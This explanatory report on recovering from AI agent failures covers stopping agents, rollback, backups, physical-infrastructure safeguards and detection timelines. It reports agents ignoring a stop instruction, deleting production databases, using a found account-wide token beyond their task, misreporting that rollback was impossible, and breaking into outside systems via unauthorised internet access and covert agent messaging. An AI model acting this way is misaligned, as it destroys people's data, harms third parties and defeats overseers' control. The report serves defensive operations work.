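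The main reason is probably that a trace seldom interrupts anyone's work, whereas a blocking rule with a 0.5% false-positive rate would refuse 5,000 harmless calls a day in the million-call example. A lack of products matters less, because Toyoda and colleagues list about a dozen gateways that can inspect an agent's tool traffic, several of them open source. Teams can avoid most false refusals by first blocking only a few actions that an agent should never take. For example, a rule that stops the prod-api agent from deleting backups would almost never block legitimate work.

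## Recovery: stopping an agent, undoing its actions and restoring data

By the time an alarm reaches an engineer who can act on it, the agent has usually done some damage and may be doing more. People often call everything the engineer does next "rollback", so the word can mean any of four operations.

| Operation | What it does | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Prevents further actions | Anything the agent has already done |
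| Return to an earlier version of the agent | Changes its model, instructions, tools or memory | The systems it acted on |
| Reverse its changes | Puts back particular records or settings | Consequences outside those records |
| Restore from backup | Rebuilds a database or service as of a past moment | Legitimate changes made since the backup |

Rolling the prod-api agent back to last week's version changes only its future behavior. If the agent overwrote a table this morning, the table still contains the wrong data.

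### Stopping the agent

Suppose the prod-api agent has begun restarting healthy services. To stop it completely, the engineer has to:

1. switch off whatever starts it, such as the alert that triggers a new task;
2. revoke its credentials, including refresh tokens and any other keys it may have found;
3. freeze the work it has queued elsewhere, such as scheduled scripts;
4. end its running processes and those of any agents it delegated to;
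5. check the cloud provider's log for changes that arrive after the stop.

Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Ending the agent's process does not cancel a clean-up script it scheduled for 5 AM, or a deletion the cloud provider has already accepted. A sudden stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a database half converted to a new format. When that is a risk, it may be better to let the current step finish and block the next one.

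The stop also has to work whether or not the model follows instructions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a user of the Cursor editor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane is not a neutral witness, because he had just lost his company's database to an agent in Cursor. But a typed message is only another input to the model, so nobody should rely on it to stop an agent.

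There is little evidence on how well stopping works in practice. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched public sources for reports of people using recovery features in real work, covering 26 coding agents and 12 systems for running long-lived agents. Of the 128 reports found, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. One category combines human approval with interruption. Of its 22 reports, 7 described a full recovery and 9 a failure. The 22 include both cases of a person halting a runaway loop and cases of an agent bypassing an approval, so they give no success rate for stopping alone.

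None of these figures are failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. AI models assigned the initial labels, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

Even a perfect stop can come too late. The deletion at Crane's company took nine seconds.

### Returning to an earlier version of the agent

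An update to an agent's model, instructions, tools or stored memory can make the agent behave worse. To reverse the update, an engineer stops the current version, restores the last one that passed its tests, and removes any memory entries that may have caused the problem. The agent should then get new credentials and complete test tasks before it returns to the live system. Reversing an update is possible only if the organisation kept a record of each version and the provider still offers the old model.

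Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this kind of rollback on a simulated robot over six rounds of upgrades to its skills. Installing each new version immediately gave 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. A staged process, which tried out each version before activating it, had no unsafe activations and 67.4% task success. When a skill's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback, which the simulation's designers had built in from the start, succeeded in 79.8% of scenarios.

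Returning an agent to a saved point in the middle of a task is riskier. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that the restored agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect, or regain authority that should have lapsed. Suppose an engineer approves one restart of prod-api at 3:48 and the agent uses the approval at 3:49. If someone then restores the agent to its 3:48 state, it again holds an unused approval and may restart the service a second time. The remedy is to record used approvals and irreversible actions outside the state that gets restored.

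*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rewound agent can also conflict with other agents that have kept working. Hapuarachchi found 27 reports of people resuming an agent from a saved point, and only one described a full recovery. Typically, the user had to delete old locks by hand first, or the session came back without its settings.

### Reversing the agent's changes

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the agent commits the transaction, the engineer can cancel it and leave the data unchanged. After the commit, the engineer needs a snapshot or a compensating action. A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and restoring it discards all later changes. A compensating action, such as a refund for a mistaken charge, offsets an earlier action.

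| What the agent did | Possible reversal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a setting | Put back the old value | Effects of the wrong value while it was live |
| Charged a customer twice | Refund one charge | Two extra lines on the statement, perhaps an overdraft fee |
| Sent an email | None, only a correction | The recipient has read it |
| Disclosed a password | Replace the password | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |
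| Disclosed medical records | None | Outsiders know the contents |

Only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but an action that is reversible in principle may still have no tested procedure for undoing it.

Later legitimate changes make an agent's actions harder to undo. Suppose that at 10 AM an agent sets the wrong price on 500 products. By 2 PM, staff have put 40 of those products on sale at new prices, and 300 orders have come in. Restoring a snapshot from 9:59 would correct the agent's mistake but erase the 300 orders. Writing the old prices back to all 500 products would keep the orders but overwrite the 40 sale prices.

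A more careful rule is to restore the old price only where the record still holds the price the agent set. The engineer can then correct 460 products automatically and review the other 40. This requires a log of each product's old and new price, which a trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings would not provide. Some of the 300 customers have bought at the wrong price, and someone will have to decide whether to honour it.

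Coding agents have the same problem. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated to.

When several changes depend on each other, the order of reversal matters. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts the saga, a database technique that pairs each step of a long task with a compensating action. SagaLLM records the inputs, outputs and dependencies of each step, so that compensation can work even if the agent that took the step is no longer available. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) compensates dependent actions before the actions they depend on. If an agent created a network and then a server on it, RAC would remove the server first.

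However, before that design compensates for anything, it retries temporary errors and then asks the model to find another way to do the job. Agents tend to choose more powerful tools after a failure, as the tests of tool choice showed, so the search for an alternative needs the same permission limits as the original action.

### What tests of undo have found

Many recovery tests cover cases where nobody knows whether there is anything to undo. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, and the service does so, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

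In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a change to a database's structure. They ran each task once normally and once with the fault, under otherwise identical conditions. Two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the models recovered from the fault in the matching run only 46.7% of the time.

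When the agents simply retried, they caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. Sah and colleagues also had them attach an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. At the three services that supported these keys, recovery rose to 100% with no duplicates, up from 65% with simple retries in the case of the wire transfer. But the other services ignored the keys, so overall recovery rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and the uncertainty was too large to establish a general advantage.

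The models had only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little about the best current agents from the exact percentages. However, Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial models. No model can tell from a timeout alone whether a payment went through. It is safest to treat the outcome as unknown and check with the service before trying again, which is possible only if the service offers a way to check. The companies that run those services therefore have to do much of the necessary work. Despite the benchmark's name, its main test measures whether an agent avoids repeating an action more than whether it can undo one.

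*Atomix* (2026) comes closer to testing undo. It adds a layer that retries failed calls, compensates for reversible effects and filters out duplicates. In tests with 30 simulated retail tasks per setting and a 30% fault rate, agents with the full layer completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished reversals. The rate for six alternatives, including a saga, was between 0% and 7%. The advantage is large even though the small sample gives the 57% result a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 73%. But more than four in ten tasks still failed or left something to clean up. The 30% fault rate is also much higher than most live systems would have on an ordinary day.

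Recovery can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. It also describes Planarian, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. On rollback, Planarian carries out the compensating actions, which helps only if they exist and succeed.

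Very little of this research has reached products. None of the 38 products and agent systems that Hapuarachchi examined compensates for an agent's effects on outside services, although two clean up their own failed writes. The 38 systems mostly rely on approvals, sandboxes and restoring local files. Only one of the 15 reports of rollback in real use described a full recovery. Hapuarachchi also found no public report of anyone operating 11 of the 12 research systems in the study. Hapuarachchi co-wrote *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* and so has an interest in concluding that products lack compensation, but discloses this. A company that wants an agent's mistaken charges refunded automatically will probably have to build the refund step itself.

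Success rates also don't measure how long a recovery would take or how much data a service would lose. *Always-On Agents* notes that research on agent memory has not adopted recovery time and recovery point objectives, although database engineers have long used them.

### Three deleted databases

To restore data, engineers choose a backup from before the damage, build a separate copy from it and check the copy. They then add back the legitimate changes made since the backup and send users to the repaired copy. Three well-known deletions by coding agents show how much can go wrong before these steps begin.

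In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the platform would separate development databases from live ones.

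In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes the loss of a platform that held two and a half years of coursework for DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources according to a state file, its record of what exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating them again. Grigorev noticed and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

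Grigorev told Claude to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. Claude put that file in place and ran a command that destroys everything the file lists, which now included the live platform. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the interrupted command also contributed, because cleaning up after it led to the deletion. Claude had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

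On 24 April 2026, an agent was working in a test environment at Crane's company PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, to delete the volume, which contained the live database.

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
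|---|---|---|---|
| Access used | The agent's access to the live database | Cloud access on Grigorev's computer, through Terraform | An account-wide token found in a file |
| Where the backups lay | With Replit, as part of its rollback feature | In AWS, where the same command deleted them; AWS also had a snapshot he couldn't see | On the deleted volume; Railway also had offsite copies |
| Length of interruption | No reliable figure | About 24 hours | About two days without current data |
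| What came back | The data, according to Lemkin | The full database, according to Grigorev | All the data, according to Railway; Crane confirmed the recovery |
| How | Lemkin used Replit's rollback | AWS staff restored the hidden snapshot | Railway staff restored a copy |

All three owners got their data back. But Grigorev and Crane relied on copies they could not see and had not planned for, so their recoveries are poor evidence that either was ready.

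### Applying RTO and RPO to DataTalks.Club

Grigorev doesn't mention any recovery targets. Suppose he had set an RTO of 4 hours and an RPO of 24 hours. His automatic backup ran at 2 AM, the deletion happened at about 11 PM the same day, and the platform was back online at about 10 PM the next day.

interruption = 11 PM to 10 PM the next day ≈ 23 hours

data at risk = 2 AM to 11 PM ≈ 21 hours

Grigorev rounds the interruption to 24 hours. By these approximate times, he would have missed the RTO by about 19 hours and met the RPO with about 3 hours to spare. But if hundreds of students had handed in homework that evening, a 24-hour RPO would have been a poor target.

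Grigorev reports that all the homework assignments were visible afterwards and that the main table of answers had 1,943,200 rows. He gives no count from before the deletion and doesn't say when AWS took the hidden snapshot. If it was the 2 AM snapshot, answers submitted during the next 21 hours would be missing unless he recovered them another way.

Most of the delay came from having to rely on AWS. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and about 90 minutes after the deletion AWS confirmed that it had a snapshot. The support engineer then had to pass the case to an internal team, which took most of the following day.

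Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the backup every night, in about 20 to 30 minutes. It runs a query to check that the database works, then switches the copy off and keeps it for a day. After another deletion he could start that copy instead of waiting for AWS, and would probably meet a 4-hour RTO. The query only counts the rows in one table, so it would not detect subtly wrong data. He could still lose up to a day of work. A tighter RPO would require more frequent backups or point-in-time recovery, which logs changes between backups.

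### What PocketOS lost

Crane wrote his account on 25 April, before the recovery. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Drivers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover any newer data.

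Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery the next day. Crane credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out, while Cooper told ABC News that it took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says slightly more cautiously that the data was restored "apparently in full", and reproduces Crane's post confirming the recovery.

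Since both sides agree, it is very unlikely that PocketOS permanently lost three months of data. Reports differ mainly because some rely on Crane's first post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours seem to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post, since the current data came back only after about two days. A similar entry, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, describes Grigorev's data as lost even though he got it back. Adding up permanent losses from such entries would give too high a total.

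Some smaller losses remain possible. Neither side has published a comparison of the data before and after, and Railway doesn't give the age of the copy it restored. Any bookings the rental firms entered into the three-month-old database over the weekend would also have had to be merged with the recovered data.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens all had full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route gave more access than needed. The narrower tokens he lists for customers' own use limit which projects a token can reach, but not which operations it can perform. Crane wanted a token that could add web domains but not delete a database, so his complaint seems largely justified.

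Railway's customers could not have counted on the company's own backups to restore a deleted volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up their own, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. But in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee told another customer that the same API function deletes a volume immediately and permanently. That customer's volume was deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's. The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or the backups may not have covered that case.

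Railway now delays deletions through the API for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website. This is better protection because customers can use it without having to reach the chief executive, but it covers only the deletion of a whole volume. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS and was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

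### Backups that the agent can delete

A backup reduces risk only if it is likely to survive whatever destroys the original.

chance of permanent loss = chance of deletion × chance that the backup is then unusable

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of deleting a database in a given year, and a backup kept elsewhere has a 5% chance of being unusable. The chance of permanent loss that year is 0.1%. If the same credential can delete both and a single request does so, the backup will almost certainly be gone too, and the chance of permanent loss is close to 2%. More copies under that credential would barely help.

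At least one backup copy should therefore be kept in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The program that writes the backups should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones, and the storage provider should refuse to delete any copy before a set date, even if the owner asks.

Grigorev now keeps some backups that Terraform doesn't manage, retains old versions of backup files and has turned on deletion protection. He acknowledges that someone can still remove that protection from the command line, so an agent with his full cloud access could too. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, which may be the more important change. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

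Permission to change backup settings can be as dangerous as permission to delete a backup. For example, switching off point-in-time recovery on a simple Railway database also deletes the archive by default, although a person can review the change before it takes effect.

A separate account with the same provider is still vulnerable to the provider's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes such a mistake, which did not involve AI agents. Google Cloud deleted a $124 billion fund's systems, and the fund's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss. A backup with another company saved the data. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline.

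Backups also expire, so the most recent clean copy may be gone by the time anyone notices that an agent has corrupted data. Railway's *Backups* lists daily backups that last 6 days and weekly ones that last 27. If an agent starts writing wrong values to a database with both schedules and someone notices ten days later, every remaining daily backup contains some of the damage. The newest clean copy is a weekly one, which may date from up to seven days before the damage began. Restoring it could discard as much as 17 days of legitimate work.

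## AI that acts on physical infrastructure

Restoring a backup cannot undo physical effects such as water spilled from a tank. When an agent's tool calls move equipment, recovery means bringing the equipment to a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm, and then running the service by hand until the automation is fit to use again.

Suppose an agent runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The pumps deliver 3 cubic metres a minute and the town uses 1, so the tank gains 2. One evening the agent misreads a sensor and leaves the pumps running when the tank has room for only 30 more cubic metres. It will overflow in 15 minutes, and an engineer can prevent this only if

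time to raise the alarm + time to understand it + time to stop the pumps < 15 minutes

If these steps take 4, 6 and 3 minutes, the engineer has 2 minutes to spare. If the engineer arrives too late, the tank floods the street. A late response to a deleted database prolongs the interruption, but the backup is usually still there.

If the engineer revokes the agent's credentials, the pumps may keep following the last command they received. Someone then has to switch them off, unless the tank has a float switch that cuts the power at a set water level regardless of the agent's commands. Switching the pumps off is only safe temporarily. If the tank holds 300 cubic metres, the town has five hours of water, so the recovery time objective (RTO) is in effect five hours, and staff must be running the pumps by hand before then.

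The safe state also differs between machines. Switching off is safe for these pumps for a few hours, but dangerous for a ventilator keeping a patient alive. Engineers therefore have to choose the safe state for each machine in advance.

### Advice and commands

The agent in this example issues commands, but an AI system could instead tell an operator that the tank is nearly full and leave the operator to control the pumps. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) makes this distinction throughout. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ACSC) wrote the guidance with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the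 UK.

For AI that only advises, the agencies suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They want operators to limit such control unless a person is involved. Where AI rewrites the control logic, they say a safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor should trigger human involvement. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

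An AI that gives advice is safer than one that acts directly only if the operator can tell when the advice is wrong. If an operator follows a bad recommendation about the pumps, the street floods just as it would if an agent ran them. Having a person in the loop may achieve little, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For the tank, that could mean walking over and reading the gauge.

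### What the guidance asks for

CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The logs should record the AI under a different identity from ordinary users and machines. Operators should also define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. A backup can restore the control settings, though it can't reverse physical effects that have already occurred.

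The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. If the tank's controller sends its readings to an outside system that has no route to the pumps, a mistaken or hijacked model can give bad advice but cannot start a pump.

Under the guidance, every process that uses AI should be able to fail safely by reverting to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance standard, and their incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also specify when they can disable AI features in vendors' products, and ask whether those products work without a constant internet connection. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment and move to realistic non-production systems, including real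 hardware, before the AI is used in the live plant.

Many of the tools for physical infrastructure predate AI agents. The agencies ask operators to add AI failures to their existing functional safety procedures, so a plant with good interlocks and practised manual operation starts with better recovery tools than many software companies. But the guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run the system without it, and the more reliable the AI is, the fewer chances they have to practise. Operators could test the fallback by switching the AI off during a quiet shift and timing the handover to manual operation.

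The guidance is voluntary, and each operator sets its own thresholds. It acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly aimed at office and business IT, that AI may not meet the safety certifications some equipment requires, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial use. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for this system is replacing equipment too early, although missing a failure could be far worse.

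### Where AI already controls equipment

There is little evidence that AI agents control public infrastructure. In the guidance's table of uses, predictive machine learning models mostly work near the equipment, where they detect faults or forecast maintenance, while language models and agents are used in the higher-level business networks. The closest example to direct control is the small pre-trained models that some modern industrial controllers run for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a safe state. These models are very different from an agent that chooses its own steps. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common any of them are.

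The US Federal Aviation Administration has begun rolling out an AI-enhanced tool, SMART, as part of its overhaul of air traffic control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The article also reports that the tool's maker denied it had any part in that November's flight groundings. It doesn't describe SMART's safeguards or say whether SMART issues commands.

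This evidence doesn't establish how much authority AI has in power stations, waterworks, transport or hospitals. AI may have authority there that operators haven't disclosed, since they have security reasons to keep quiet about their control systems. The claim that AI's authority is growing faster than the controls on it remains largely untested in these sectors.

Scientific laboratories have published more. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) reports what it calls the first deployment of a multi-agent system based on language models in a working synchrotron, the Advanced Light Source in California. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator, used here to produce intense X-rays for experiments. Staff at a similar facility, the Advanced Photon Source (APS) in Illinois, give a fuller account of safeguards.

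### Keeping the agent away from the motors

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) treat the agent as a fallible operator. They keep the software that runs the model separate from the tool server that controls the instruments. When the agent asks the tool server for an image at a given position, fixed code moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in the right order. Staff have repeatedly changed models and agent software without editing the instrument-control code.

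Du and colleagues recommend enforcing physical limits outside the model as well. The equipment's own firmware or control system should limit movement, speed and exposure where possible, and the tool's code should do so otherwise. A request outside those limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and an operator must be able to override the agent immediately. They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that is read-only by default and opens individual write channels as a task requires. A change to the agent's code cannot lift that restriction.

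A person should confirm any action that changes the state of an instrument, modifies data on the host computer or cannot be undone. But one of the facility's tool servers, BAIT MCP, has no confirmation step of its own and relies on the agent software to provide one. If someone connects agent software without one, the agent's commands will move equipment without review.

BAIT MCP does block one dangerous kind of command, an agent's attempt to move a motor during a scan. It passes every request to a queue server that can run only one operation at a time, and the scan occupies the only slot. The agent can still read the motor's position. The protection doesn't cover commands typed directly into the control system or an operator moving the motor by hand, because neither goes through the queue. Du and colleagues therefore want a shared lock, as close to the equipment as possible, that any person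 or program must hold before moving it.

What the facility has deployed is more modest than the full design.

| What the AI does | Example at the APS | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a finding | Counts two years of failures in the monitors that track the beam's position | In use |
| Drafts a command for a person to review | AutoPILOT, an assistant for planning measurements | Under development |
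| Starts a tested routine | Scans a sample, or measures the quality of the electron beam | In use |
| Writes control settings of its own choosing | The accelerator's agent platform, Osprey, can allow this | Outside the current uses |

At one X-ray microscope, a scientist chose what to study and asked an AI agent for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent located the boundary, fitted a line to it, calculated the coordinates of its centre and sent a single scan command.

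Most agent work on the accelerator is read-only. In one case, the agent searched electrical measurements for the source of an unwanted 60 Hz movement in the beam and found a power supply that staff have scheduled for inspection. Where the agent can write, Osprey checks each request against a list of permitted channels and their limits. This caution is sensible because every experiment depends on the accelerator's single control system, which has a few million channels. Osprey cannot yet resolve conflicts between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this has not been a practical problem while agents have so little write access, but they expect to need a solution as agents become more autonomous.

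The account supports the view that careful teams can match an agent's authority to their controls. But the people who run the facility wrote it, and they give no rates for errors, blocked commands or operator overrides. The design's central hub, which would connect agents to tools across the facility, does not yet exist. Laboratories can also usually postpone an experiment, unlike hospitals, which must supply patients' oxygen without delay.

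### Returning a robot to an earlier skill

Updates can make a physical system dangerous even when each of its actions looks acceptable. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot whose new gripping skill succeeds more often but uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. The procedure for recovering from a failed grip relied on that check. But every grip stays below the hard force limit, so a gate that evaluates one action at a time approves them all.

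Their April 2026 test of staged upgrades, mentioned earlier, used a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each of the three skills, they prepared six harmless new versions and eight deliberately faulty ones. Some faulty versions were incompatible with the rest of the software, some required wider permissions, and others behaved erratically or were harder to recover from. Initial checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 harmless ones.

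Versions that passed went through a sandbox and then a shadow stage, in which the new version received the same inputs as the current one but controlled nothing. About 40% of the problems found in these two stages appeared only in the shadow stage. Shadow testing is useful because it doesn't move the equipment, but for the same reason it can't show how a version would respond to the results of its own movements.

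Staged upgrades were safer than immediate ones but raised the task completion rate less. A robot that never upgraded completed 65.5% of tasks, and staged upgrades improved on that by only about a quarter as much as immediate upgrades did, although Qin and colleagues say the staged process preserves most of the benefit. With 15 runs, the difference in task completion between staged and immediate upgrades could be due to chance. The difference in safety is clearer, since 28.2% of task runs broke or nearly broke a safety policy with immediate upgrades, compared with 9.4% with staged ones.

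The success rate of about 80% for rollback comes from 240 attempts in which sensor noise, delayed arm movements or a different distribution of objects was introduced after a new version took control. The rate would have fallen to an estimated 58% if the initial checks had ignored whether a version was recoverable, and to an estimated 52% without monitoring after activation. These estimates come mostly from recalculating recorded runs, but new runs without monitoring gave results within two percentage points of the estimate.

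If the arm has dropped or crushed a part, reinstalling an earlier skill will not undo that. The simulation also cannot show how often rollback would work on a real robot. If rollback failed one time in five on a production line, the arm would need a separate way to stop, such as a switch that cuts power to its motors. Cutting the power also carries a risk, because an arm without brakes may drop whatever it is holding.

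## How AI laboratories detected and stopped their own agents in 2026

A cut-off switch helps only if someone notices in time that an agent has gone wrong. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. Enough dates are known for some of these incidents to work out how long the laboratory took to notice, stop the agents and warn the people affected.

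### What happened when

| Agents and target | Event | Detection by the laboratory | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google: incident in a test | May | | | |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Australian government |
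| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link made 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | | | 25 September |
| OpenAI: internet access from a training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | | Late September |

A blank means only that the date is missing. The company may still have detected the event quickly or told those affected. The rows for Anthropic and Google have too few dates to show how fast either company reacted.

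According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a hacking test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers. Another agent had the more ordinary task of researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public files from a Medicare portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

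*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes milder incidents. In one, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

### Slow disclosure and slow detection

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts:

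time to publication = time to detect + time to notify + time to publish

Two incidents have dates complete enough to separate the parts. The table counts from the first day of each event and uses Australian dates for the Medicare breach and the email.

| Incident | Detect | Notify | Publish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 13 days | 96 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |

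*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 84 days between the breach and the email, one more than in the table. The article seems to use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

The 96 days overstate the time OpenAI took to notice by at least 42 days. Anthropic disclosed its earliest incident between 91 and 120 days after it happened, but those two dates don't establish when the company noticed. It might have noticed within an hour and spent three months investigating, or noticed in the last week of July.

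A laboratory can also have good reasons to publish late, since describing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. Under a reporting framework that OpenAI published on 16 September, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track". But the risk of helping attackers doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. OpenAI attributed the 29-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not know about the weakness during that time and so could not fix it.

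OpenAI sent the warning to a public mailbox that the recipient's staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. The warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Organisations that want early warnings from AI companies therefore need a contact address that staff also check at night.

### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists several earlier warning signs. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

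On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders handling the July incident did not know how significant the communication between agents was.

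How long OpenAI took to detect the behaviour thus depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as detection. One team saw the behaviour at about the time agents first gained unauthorised internet access, but the company took another eight weeks to connect its agents with harm to an outsider. The alarm on 19 July concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored.

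The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then caught and contained the intrusion on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell whose model was responsible. Only the operator could identify the agents as its own.

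Stopping the agents also took days. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. That is a fair reading, but it is not evidence that technology was missing. OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but had not switched them on for these tests. On 27 June the alarm worked, and people decided to let the run continue.

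### Pauses and wider monitoring

Right after the breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

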